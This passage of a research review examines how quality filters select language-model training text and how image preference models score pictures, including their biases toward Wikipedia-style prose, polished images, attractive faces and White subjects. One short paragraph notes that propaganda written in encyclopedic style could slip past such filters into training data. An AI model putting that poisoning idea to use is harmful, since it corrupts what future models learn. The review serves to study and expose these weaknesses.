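They had expected the filters to score organisations' pages higher, since organisations can afford editors, but nearly all the filters scored individuals' pages higher, even within the same topic. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Pages by people in prestigious occupations scored slightly higher, but a country's scores had no significant relationship with its economic output. Pages from Asia scored poorly mainly on the English filters, partly because those filters misclassified the names of products and places as another language.

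The result for individuals complicates the simplest reading of the newspaper study, that quality filters favour the powerful. A home inspector's website probably scores badly because it reads like an advertisement. Even so, some trades end up supplying less of the training data than others. Filters for toxic text affect particular groups more directly. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found that these filters disproportionately flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans, and that their two annotators would have kept most of the flagged text they reviewed.

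Newer filters have reversed some of the GPT-3 filter's rankings. *AboutMe* and the newspaper study both found that the GPT-3 filter tended to score news highly. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a filter trained on the same exemplars as DataComp-LM's gave a score of zero to many well-formed, informative pages, probably because it had learned to treat news articles and other text not in question-and-answer form as low quality. The same article could therefore have passed as good text in 2020 and failed in 2024.

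### Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia

An obvious remedy is to grade pages for what they teach instead of comparing them with favoured sources. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether FineWeb-Edu's filter and two similar ones from Nvidia do this. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10 percent of the original length. They then scored both versions with the filters.

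| Filter | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Newly passing at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |

The last column follows the paper's results section. The abstract instead gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu, and the paper's table lists only average scores, so it doesn't show which figure is right. Either figure is large compared with the share of text that FineWeb-Edu normally accepts, which is about 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens, though the newly passing share is measured in documents rather than tokens.

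One of the documents is a customer's review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips. The original, written in the first person, scores 0.52. The rewritten version, which has a heading and calls the customer "a user", scores 2.76, which rounds up to a pass. Rewriting also raises the score of a blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku from −0.04 to 1.79. It hardly changes the score of a lesson plan on binary code, which was 4.17 to begin with.

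Some of the average increase may be legitimate. Llama 3 was told to reward coherence and clear organisation, and a tidier page can be easier to teach from. A language model can also alter content while rewriting, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that some rewritten text will contain errors. But tidying can't explain why a tea review comes close to the grade for an introductory textbook section. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas they tested, which suggests a general preference for the style.

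The fault could be in the small filter or in the grades it was trained on. To find out, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students grade 100 documents using the same instructions, with three students per document. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, so at least some of the overrating was already in the training data.

The 0.77 figure probably doesn't hold for web pages in general. The 100 documents came from those whose scores had changed most with rewriting, which are the most likely to have misled a grader that responds to style. The sample was also spread evenly over Llama's grades, so it contained far more highly graded pages than a random sample would. A grader that makes mistakes in both directions tends to overrate the pages it grades highest.

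People can also exploit this weakness to get text into training sets. Someone who wants a language model to be trained on propaganda could publish it written like an encyclopedia article, and such a filter would be more likely to let it through.

### What a high score picks out

Developers often describe filters trained on exemplars as finding web pages that resemble the exemplars. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. If the classifier is as accurate as possible and sees equal numbers of exemplars and web pages, its score for a document x is

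score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is how common such a document is among the exemplars and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. A document can therefore score well by being rare on the web, even if it is not very typical of the exemplars.

Suppose recipes make up 2 percent of the exemplars and 4 percent of web pages, while physics explanations make up 1 percent of the exemplars and 0.1 percent of web pages. A recipe scores 0.02 / 0.06, or 0.33. A physics explanation scores 0.01 / 0.011, or 0.91. The filter ranks physics explanations far above recipes, although the developer's exemplars include twice as many recipes.

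Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on text filtered with increasing strictness, using several sets of exemplars. They measured how many school science questions each model answered correctly on the ARC-Easy benchmark and how well it predicted the text of the exemplars. Stricter filtering generally improved the answers. If the filter worked by finding text like the exemplars, stricter filtering should also have improved the predictions, but for most sets of exemplars the predictions improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two of the sets, the strictest filtering left the model worse at predicting the exemplars than a model trained on unfiltered text.

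To explain this, they split one set of exemplars into ten groups by the filter's score. As filtering became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the top-scoring exemplars and became much worse at predicting the bottom-scoring ones, which looked most like ordinary web text. In effect, the filter discards part of the collection the developer chose as the standard. The part it favours happens to be closest to the benchmark questions, so the answers improve.

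A filtered set might therefore be better training data than the exemplars themselves. Exemplar sets are usually too small to train on, so Nait Saada and colleagues made a large one from the top-scoring 20 percent of web text. They then trained a new filter with this set as its exemplars and kept the top 1 percent of web text. A model trained on that 1 percent reached 53.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained directly on the 20 percent. But the exemplars here were also filtered web text, so the result may show mainly that a strict filter works better than a loose one. It is weaker evidence that filtered text would be better training data than a large library of carefully chosen books.

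They also propose a test of whether a score measures a kind of quality that doesn't depend on a benchmark. When clean and dirty text are of the same kind, a model trained on the clean text should sometimes predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. They found this pattern when they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in a growing share of documents, but not when they ordered web pages by a filter's score. A model trained on high-scoring pages was generally no better at predicting low-scoring pages than a model trained on the low-scoring pages themselves. This would be expected if scores separate different kinds of writing, such as explanations and shop listings, more than better and worse examples of the same kind.

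### Benchmark gains and the meaning of quality

The argument for filtering is that it improves model performance. Penedo and colleagues trained identical models on 350 billion tokens each of FineWeb and the filtered FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised the score from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on the full ARC set of science questions. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25 percent, so the model's lead over guessing grew by half, from 8 to 12 points.

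Li and colleagues also held the size and training of a larger model constant and found that its MMLU score ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on the filter. Filtering also helps in languages other than English. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) report that their best filter raised average benchmark accuracy by about two points in both Chinese and Spanish.

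These results are a kind of evidence for text filters that the LAION predictor lacked when Schuhmann chose it by looking at the pictures it ranked highly. A developer can train a model on the selected text and test whether it answers more questions correctly. But a benchmark measures usefulness for a particular purpose, and exam questions favour text that resembles a textbook. Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-off of 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and tests of other abilities. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, while the one trained on the unfiltered version was better at predicting Reddit, Twitter and the web at large. FineWeb-Edu also contains proportionally less text on entertainment, business and travel, so someone building a model to write film dialogue might reasonably prefer the unfiltered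 version.

People's judgments of quality also don't always match how useful a text is for training. Li and colleagues found that human quality judgments had "only limited value" for identifying good training data. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) built a filter for what most readers would call good writing, grading text on accuracy, clarity, grammar and depth. Their French and English models trailed others of similar size on benchmarks, but a language model acting as judge tended to prefer their prose. When the team then trained a model on data that included the benchmarks' test questions, its scores became competitive and its prose got somewhat worse.

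The models in that comparison differ in much besides their filters, and the judge was not a person. In the team's own small-scale trial, text chosen by their filter did about as well on benchmarks as FineWeb-Edu. The team also found that common filters give very high scores to copies of benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web, so strict filtering can increase a model's exposure to the test. It is unclear how much of the gain from filtering comes from this exposure.

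Turki and colleagues hypothesise that quality is a measurable density of information and logical coherence, not a matter of preference. Their best evidence is that a filter trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages much as a French filter did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A model trained on the Nordic filter's selection even scored slightly higher on average than one trained on the French filter's. A preference specific to French prose could not explain this, but a preference for certain formats could, because the exemplars in every language included similar material, such as exam questions and answers to instructions. Turki and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, and the Wikipedia experiment makes it more plausible. Rewriting pages in each language while keeping their content, then scoring both versions, would help to separate the effects of content and format.

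The benefit of filtering also depends on how much computing power a developer has. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a small random sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, including one made with the DataComp-LM filter. They measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text, one of them educational pages from FineWeb-Edu. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when computing power was limited, but the best when models were large enough and trained for long enough. Large models also benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

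Mohri and colleagues estimate that models trained on the full Common Crawl would overtake those trained on a moderately filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. This is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and the pages date from before 2023, when the web contained little AI-generated text. They still expect filtering to matter when computing power is scarce, as it is for nearly every developer today. If they are right, a low score often means that training on a page is a poor use of limited computing power, even if the page isn't badly written.

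## Image preference models and deliberately unconventional pictures

Unlike the LAION predictor and the text filters, most image preference models use the prompt, so in principle they could score a blurred photograph low when the user wanted a passport picture and high when the user asked for blur. In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, focusing on what they call anti-aesthetic pictures, which are gloomy, blurred, clashing or distorted on purpose. Satire and protest art often use such effects, as do photographers who want to suggest motion or unease. The team presented the work at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026).

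### How the test works

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) began with 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short descriptions. For each caption, they drew two to four traits at random from the rating guidelines of VisionReward, a scorer that treats clarity, lighting, colour, emotion and other qualities separately. The guidelines describe what a bad picture looks like for each trait. The team gave the caption and these descriptions to Qwen3-VL, a large language model that also handles images, and had it write a prompt requesting the bad traits. Examples on their poster include a skier with heavy blur, noise and a chaotic composition, and a fire hydrant with dark lighting and warped shapes. An artist would probably choose effects to suit a purpose, so these random combinations are only a rough stand-in for real requests.

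Ten image generators each made one picture from the plain caption and another from the unusual prompt. Each scorer then received both pictures with the unusual prompt, and the team recorded which one scored higher.

The team used Qwen3-VL again, this time to judge which picture better matched the unusual prompt, and dropped the ties. They checked its answers against those of 18 people, who rated 40 examples between them. Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Excluding ties, the model and the people agreed 92 percent of the time. The question is fairly objective, since a person can see which picture has more of the requested blur without liking either. But 40 examples is a small sample, and the team left out pictures that might upset people, so the check is least informative about the gloomiest ones.

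### Which picture scored higher

BLIP, like CLIP, learned to match pictures with text and had no preference training. The other scorers in the table, including MPS and HPS (the predecessor of HPSv2), are preference models, which learned from people's choices. The last column, from Ma and colleagues, gives the share of choices by HPSv3's own raters that each scorer predicted. Ma and colleagues tested a larger version of CLIP than Guo and colleagues did, and tested HPSv2 instead of HPSv2.1.

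| Scorer | Gave the higher score to the picture that fits the unusual prompt | Predicted the choice of HPSv3's raters |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | – |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 48.6% |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| HPS | 83.5% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 58.6% |
| MPS | 70.6% | 64.3% |
| HPSv2.1 / HPSv2 | 56.5% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 76.9% |

The results for BLIP and CLIP show that the prompts were simple enough for small models to match with pictures. HPSv3 chose the wrong picture in about 62 percent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Yet it is the best of these scorers at predicting its raters' choices, which CLIP predicts no better than chance. Guo and colleagues say that preference models do find pleasing pictures, as their makers claim, and that the problem is the task itself.

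PickScore is an exception to the pattern because it comes second in the last column and still does well on unusual prompts. One possible reason is that visitors to the Pick-a-Pic app wrote their own prompts, so they often preferred the picture that gave them what they had asked for. PickScore's remaining errors may not mean much, because GPT-5, which the team ran as a second judge, agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85.3 percent of pairs, almost exactly PickScore's figure. HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 fail most clearly.

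The test is also one-sided. The published figures, apart from BLIP's, imply that the unusual picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten or more, so a scorer that always favoured blur would do very well. BLIP's accuracy and error figures are inconsistent with the others, perhaps because of a misprint. A fuller test would also run the same pairs with the plain caption and count how often the higher score moves to the other picture. An earlier version of the data, weathon's *aas_benchmark*, already contains HPSv2, HPSv3 and ImageReward scores for both pictures with both prompts.

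### Faces, photographs and paintings

Emotion allows a cleaner comparison, because a face can change while the rest of the picture stays much the same. Guo and colleagues used Google's image generator Nano Banana to make pictures of happy people, then edit each one into a sad, an angry and a frightened version. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score only 19 percent of the time. The figure was 32 percent for fear and 44 percent for sadness. For anger, fear and sadness respectively, ImageReward's figures were 55, 49 and 77 percent, and BLIP's were 96, 79 and 95 percent. In one set of four faces on the poster, HPSv3's scores ranged from 14.6 for the happy version to 10.6 for the frightened one.

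The happy picture was always the original and the others were edits, so HPSv3 may partly be penalising traces of editing. Starting with angry faces and editing them into happy ones would test this. Mannering and colleagues also argue that the study missed attractiveness, which they identify as the factor that most affects scores for faces.

For real photographs, Guo and colleagues used the contest entries in AVA. AI models picked out 2,928 that seemed to use blur, grain, odd exposure or similar effects deliberately. They wrote two captions for each, one describing both content and style and the other only content. An image generator made a clean picture from the content-only caption, and HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that included the style. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale where most pictures fall between 0 and 15. The gap was around 8 points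 for intentional blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 for effects that imitate worn or faulty film.

Some of this gap may come from comparing photographs at least 14 years old with the output of a recent generator. Running the same comparison on ordinary, sharp AVA photographs would show how much. AVA's votes would show whether voters also disliked the photographs that HPSv3 scored lowest or disagreed about them.

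The team also scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset of art ratings, using captions written by an AI model. Their average HPSv3 score was 5.86. Nine of the 11 image generators that Ma and colleagues scored averaged higher, with the best at 10.55. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73 with a prompt that asked for Fauvism, an early-20th-century style known for unnatural colour.

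This is the weakest of the tests, because it compares scores across different prompts. HPSv3 learned only from differences between pictures that shared a prompt, so its training data don't determine how a score for one prompt compares with a score for another. If a painting scores 5.86 with its own caption and a generated picture scores 10 with a different one, the painting isn't necessarily worse by HPSv3's standard. The photograph test avoids this problem by scoring both pictures against the same caption. This test could do the same by comparing each painting with a new picture generated from its caption.

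### How HPSv3's makers selected its training data

HPSv3's training data may explain part of its preference for polish. Ma and colleagues added real photographs as an upper limit so that the data would cover a wide range of quality. They found that the LAION predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, which fits its scores for the Met's collection, and trained a replacement on 20,000 annotated images. They used the replacement to cut about five million images to 58,000. Because they discarded everything below a minimum score and kept the highest-scoring images in each category, a deliberately murky photograph had little chance of reaching a rater.

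They then tested prospective raters against twenty professional artists, who had judged 600 pairs. To pass, a rater had to give the artists' answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. The test screens out careless raters well, since someone who guessed would pass about 0.6 percent of the time. But a careful person whose taste matched the artists' on 70 percent of pairs would pass only 24 percent of the time. The artists reached 80 percent agreement. If that means a typical artist sided with the group on 80 percent of pairs, that artist would fail the test more than a third of the time. Ma and colleagues say they set no fixed standard because preference is subjective, but the entrance test held raters to one.

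The instructions to raters may matter as much. They included "do not only consider the text and image correlation", so a rater could reasonably choose a beautiful picture over one that matched the prompt better.

Between nine and 19 raters judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence of at least 0.95. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a clean portrait to a grainy one, and 40 percent prefer the grainy one. Nine raters judge each of many such pairs, and the developer keeps a pair only if at least eight of them agree. The developer would keep about 7 percent of the pairs. The clean portrait wins in 95 percent of those, because a random group of nine raters is much more likely to agree on the majority's choice than on the minority's. A scorer trained on the remaining pairs would predict that almost everyone prefers clean portraits. In Bradley–Terry terms,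 the gap between the two portraits would grow from 0.4 points to 2.9.

The real filter is harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues don't explain how they calculated confidence. It can't be the share of votes, since one of their examples has a confidence of 0.98 with eight of nine raters agreeing, and a sample record in the released data has a confidence above 0.9999 with a vote of 12 to 7. Some pairs that divided raters therefore seem to pass the filter. But they also report that raters often failed to converge on subjective cases, which a filter for agreement would tend to remove.

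The filter also covered only 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs. Ma and colleagues chose another 250,000 from HPSv2's dataset, using a model trained on a hand-picked set. The other 620,000 were random samples from Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward and choices by Midjourney users. HPSv2.1 also did badly on unusual prompts, even though agreement among raters in HPSv2's dataset averaged only 59.9 percent, compared with 76.5 percent in HPSv3's. So the filter probably isn't the whole explanation. Training HPSv3 with and without it, then testing both versions on Guo and colleagues' pairs, would measure its effect.

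Raters make mistakes, which is a good reason to filter their judgments, but filtering for agreement can't separate mistakes from differences in taste. Ma and colleagues also had HPSv3 predict a bell curve for each picture instead of a single score, to allow for uncertain or mistaken labels. But a single bell curve, like an average, can't represent two opposed groups of raters.

### What the generators produced

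If a scorer favours polish whatever the prompt, a generator trained on it could learn to ignore unusual requests. The table shows average HPSv3 scores for several generators. Guo and colleagues scored every picture here against the plain caption, so the figures indicate how conventionally good it looks. A large fall from the first column to the second means that the generator did produce something unconventional when asked. (The first column is calculated from the team's published differences.)

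| Generator | Picture from the plain caption | Picture from the unusual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore (the same model trained on PickScore) | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux's pictures hardly changed. In about 64 percent of cases, the AI judge found that its second picture matched the unusual prompt no better than its first, a significantly worse result than its base model's. DanceFlux's two rewards were CLIP and HPSv2.1. CLIP recognises unusual pictures well, but it evidently wasn't enough to offset HPSv2.1.

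Training on PickScore also made the unusual pictures look more conventional. But SD3.5M-PickScore and its base model did not differ significantly in how often the judge rated the second picture a better fit for the unusual prompt (p = 0.57). The judge counted any advantage, however small, as a success, so a slightly blurred picture passed along with a very blurred one. The result suggests that training on PickScore weakened the effects users asked for but did not make the generator leave them out more often. This fits PickScore's good results in the first test, though DanceFlux and SD3.5M-PickScore differ in base model and training method as well as reward.

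Nano Banana's ordinary pictures score about the same as Flux Dev's, but its unusual ones score far lower. This shows that a generator can make conventionally attractive pictures by default and still follow unusual requests. The model is closed, so it is unclear how Google achieved this. Google may have used a different reward, or the model may be better at following complicated prompts. Flux Krea, which was trained towards one team's taste instead of a general average, did best among the Flux models.

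A generator's tendencies affect the picture more when the prompt is shorter. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 emotionally neutral prompts, inserted an emotion such as "happy" or "sad" into each, and used BLIP to rate from 0 to 1 how well each face showed it. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces, 0.36 for sad, 0.33 for fearful and 0.27 for angry. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for all four. Nano Banana did better on the negative emotions than on happiness. Guo and colleagues note that earlier research found image generators leaning towards negative emotions, so the tendency seems to depend on the model and its training.

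The poster extends the comparison to pictures criticising war, pollution, censorship and inequality. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version above Flux Krea's in all 20 pairs the poster reports. Guo and colleagues interpret DanceFlux's versions as sanitised.

### Defaults and overrides

If a user types "a cat on a sofa", the prompt doesn't specify focus or lighting, so the generator has to choose them. A sharp, well-lit cat is a default that most people would be happy with. But if the user types "a blurred, underexposed cat on a sofa" and gets the same sharp cat, the generator has overridden the request.

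Guo and colleagues object to optimising for what people like on average when a particular person has asked for something else. They compare it to a pineapple sorter that throws out sour fruit even when the customer ordered it. They also suspect that developers avoid ugly or critical pictures to protect their own reputations. HPSv3's data don't show that motive, since Ma and colleagues describe their filters as quality control and publish the rules, but the effect is the same for a user who wanted such a picture.

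Guo and colleagues consider the objection that these traits are mostly technical flaws and that a default that pleases most people is practical. They answer that only poor clarity might count as a flaw, that even blur can be deliberate, and that developers shouldn't sacrifice a minority's experience to please the majority.

The reply gives a good reason to use majority taste as a default. A generator must fill the gaps in a prompt somehow, and choosing what most people want saves most of them the trouble of specifying it. But the reply gives little reason to override a request for something else, because people who want sharp cats lose nothing when someone else gets a blurred one. Developers may have other reasons to override a request, such as safety, but Guo and colleagues exclude unsafe pictures from their argument.

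Nearly all of the evidence about generators concerns their overriding of explicit requests, because the prompts spell out the unusual traits. It gives much less support to complaints about what generators produce by default. A request can also be implicit. Someone who types "a funeral in the rain" probably doesn't want bright colours and smiling mourners, though the prompt excludes neither. A developer can't settle such cases with a rule that gives explicit instructions priority, and a generator with a strong enough bias toward cheerful images will get them wrong.

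A preference model's score combines how well a picture fits the prompt with how polished it looks. If the bonus for polish can exceed the penalty for ignoring the prompt, a generator trained on the score can raise it by overriding the user. A developer could reduce this by scoring fit and polish separately and counting polish only between pictures that follow the prompt equally well. Guo and colleagues recommend letting users set how strongly general preferences apply, recruiting more varied raters, and disclosing what the generator optimises.

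The paper also predicts a cultural effect it calls reversed alignment. Users who keep getting polished pictures would learn to ask for them. The pictures would spread online and shape other people's taste, which would then enter the next round of preference data. The paper connects this with value capture, in which a simple measure replaces the richer goal it stood for. The experiments don't test this prediction, because doing so would require following users over time.

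*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a workshop paper at the same conference, makes a related argument from art history, noting that the prevailing taste at first rejected Impressionism, Cubism and the Bauhaus. Taste can change, as the LAION predictor's high scores for Impressionist paintings suggest, but a scorer trained on ratings from the 1870s would probably have ranked them low. The paper also argues that styles grow out of particular materials, technologies and ideas, and that models trained without that context reproduce only how the styles look. On this view, a generator that followed every request for blur would give users the pictures they asked for, but new styles would still have to come from people trying to solve a problem.

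## How image scorers rate faces, bodies and skin tone

When a picture shows a person, its score can depend on that person's looks, sex or race as well as on the picture. The captions in LAION's data suggested this, but they couldn't show whether the scores were affected by the people or by the kinds of picture they appear in. Three audits from 2026 used more controlled methods. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted generated pictures to raise their scores and recorded how the people in them changed. Mannering and colleagues asked volunteers to rank faces, then edited facial attributes one at a time. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Mingyang Xu changed only the lightness of the skin within a single photograph. The audits' results partly disagree, largely because they measured different things.

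### Raising a score by changing the noise

The random noise from which an image generator starts is a list of numbers, and changing them changes the picture even if the prompt stays the same. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, use this to improve pictures by searching for noise that leads to a higher score. If ε is the noise, p the prompt, G(ε, p) the picture and R the scorer, each step of the search is

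new ε = ε + η × gradient of [K(ε) + λR(G(ε, p), p)]

The gradient shows how a small change in each number of the noise would affect the quantity in square brackets, and each step moves all the numbers in the direction that raises that quantity. The constant η sets the step size. The penalty K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, because a generator can produce nonsense from anything else. The weight λ sets how much the score counts, and a negative λ lowers the score.

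Eyring and colleagues take at most 50 steps and combine several scorers, so that the search is less likely to exploit a flaw in one of them. Abdel Magid and colleagues took 100 steps with one scorer at a time, on three generators. Their figures therefore show which way each scorer pushes a picture, but probably overstate the change a user of the original method would get.

In the first experiment, the prompts asked for full-body photos of women and men in 35 mostly everyday situations, such as eating a pizza or holding a book. An automatic classifier checked the pictures for sexual content. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. No other scorer had as large an effect overall.

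PickScore probably learned this from its training data. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same lead author, examined random samples of that data and found that users had sometimes chosen sexualised pictures of women when the prompt had not asked for anything sexual. Kirstain and colleagues had filtered the data with a list of keywords, which can't catch a picture that the generator sexualised unprompted. They took the dataset offline when they learned of the problem.

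### Drift towards White faces

The second experiment used prompts that named an occupation but not a race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". Generators rarely produce a Black woman from such a prompt, so Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for noise that produced one. They did the same for seven other combinations of race and gender, then raised the score and checked whether the person's race or gender had changed. To classify each person, they compared the picture's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender.

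With HPS or ImageReward as the scorer, more than 80 percent of the Black subjects became White according to this classifier. Among all non-White subjects, the share who became White was 89 percent for HPS, 76 percent for ImageReward and 36 percent for CLIP. White subjects nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39 percent of female subjects to male.

When the team reversed the search to lower the score, non-White subjects mostly stayed as they were, and with HPS and ImageReward some other subjects even became Black. This is evidence against a simpler explanation of the results. The team had searched for unusual noise, so any disturbance to it might have returned the generator to its usual White doctor. In that case, the White doctor should have appeared whether the search raised or lowered the score.

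Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored three collections of synthetic pictures, grouped in matched sets that vary the person's race or gender and keep the rest roughly the same. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". These rankings don't fully explain the drift, because lowering the score shifted the pictures towards Black subjects rather than Asian ones. The matching is also imperfect, since some pictures in a set differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

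Gender differences were largest when the prompt named an occupation. The scorers tended to score women higher in occupations where most US workers are women, and men higher where most are men. This may come mostly from the pretrained models underneath the scorers rather than from raters. Those models learned from web captions, in which "nurse" probably accompanies women more often than men, so a picture of a woman scores as a better match for a prompt about a nurse.

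In *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), Cai, Qiu and colleagues found a different racial pattern. They used the generator FLUX to make pictures of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday things, and scored them against prompts that left out ethnicity. Two versions of HPS gave White people below-average scores. The highest scores went to Middle Eastern people under HPSv2.0 and Latino people under HPSv2.1. The gap between White and Middle Eastern people under HPSv2.0 works out at roughly half a standard deviation, which isn't trivial. Both studies used synthetic pictures, and a generator may light, dress or pose people of different groups differently, which could affect the scores.

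The two versions of HPS also differ on gender. HPSv2.0 scored men 0.6 standard deviations above women, while HPSv2.1 scored women slightly higher. Cai and colleagues trained a video generator with each. Before training, about 90 percent of the people in its videos were men. Training with HPSv2.0 raised this to 96 percent, and training with HPSv2.1 lowered it to 61 percent. The share of White people hardly changed, from about 89 percent before training to between 87 and 93 percent afterwards (calculated from the published deviations). A generator that already draws mostly White people can't increase their share much, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues deliberately started from pictures that left room for such a shift.

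### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues had 47 participants each rank 20 sets of four faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Comparing only the two photographs removes most differences in technical quality. Between these two, participants tended to give the higher rank to the person they later rated as more attractive.

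The study also tested the effect of the question's wording by asking some participants to rank the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Attractiveness mattered in both groups (p = 0.0018 and p = 0.0006), and significantly more in the second (p = 0.028). Favoring attractive faces is an error when the question is about fidelity, because a handsome face doesn't make a photograph more faithful, but someone asked which picture they like may reasonably choose the better-looking person. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so a high rank may have influenced the rating.

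The team then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive AI-generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real ones, enough to win about two matches in three. Attractive real faces led less attractive generated ones by only 12 points. The difference in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first simulation and 10 in the second, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Mannering and colleagues present the simulations as evidence that a leaderboard could be vulnerable, not as an estimate of distortion in an existing one. Many prompts on a public leaderboard don't involve faces, so the effect there is probably much smaller.

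To test the scorers, the researchers used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time in 100 celebrity photographs. They varied 40 attributes, including blond hair, pale skin and "attractive", which produced 16,000 edited pictures. The table shows how strongly the size of an edit correlated with the score when the prompt was "a photo of a face".

| Scorer | Attribute most correlated with the score | Correlation for "attractive" |
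|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in its top five |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not in its top five |

Mannering and colleagues treat CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls that did not learn from human preferences. This is true of CLIP, but the LAION predictor did learn from people's ratings. Its results may differ from those of preference models because its raters judged all kinds of pictures, while preference models learn from pairs that share a prompt. If both pictures in a pair show a woman in a café, her face is one of the main differences between them.

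Editing a face to look more attractive may also make it look younger or sharper, so the team checked HPSv3 on unedited photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two datasets, so attractiveness accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the scores. The relationship is weaker than the edits suggest, but there is no obvious reason for image quality scores to correlate with attractiveness at all.

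The effect is much larger when someone optimises for the score. The team gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and applied 20 steps of noise optimisation with HPSv2.1. Average attractiveness, estimated by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. In a smaller test with 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Every face was already White, so this test couldn't detect a drift towards White faces.

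Released generators produce unusually attractive people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 550 US adults rated the faces from all 23 generators as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale, although the prompts never mentioned looks. Generated faces also scored lower on automatic measures when the prompt asked for a Black, Ethiopian or Nigerian person. The difference between White and Black faces was larger in generated images than in real photographs, so bias in the measures can't fully explain it.

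Alvero and colleagues can't tell how much of this comes from preference training, because the generators also differ in their data, filters and design. They did find that seeing such faces can affect how people judge real candidates. In a simulated hiring task, participants who had seen very attractive AI-generated candidates advanced 72.5 percent of the real candidates to an interview, while participants who had seen only real candidates advanced 77.4 percent.

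### Skin lightness within one photograph

To avoid comparing different people, Xu made six copies of each of 210 real face photographs, lightening or darkening only the skin by up to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Xu did the same with 54 faces from the generator SDXL and ran four scorers on all the pictures. If a scorer favours light skin, its scores should rise steadily from the darkest copy to the lightest. If it penalises alteration, the original should score highest, and scores should fall as the skin gets either lighter or darker.

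On the generated faces, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker copies. On the real faces, this difference nearly vanished and changed sign. Xu's measure of asymmetry, which is negative when darker copies score higher, went from −0.211 to +0.032. The main effect on real faces was that altered copies scored lower, whether the skin was lightened or darkened.

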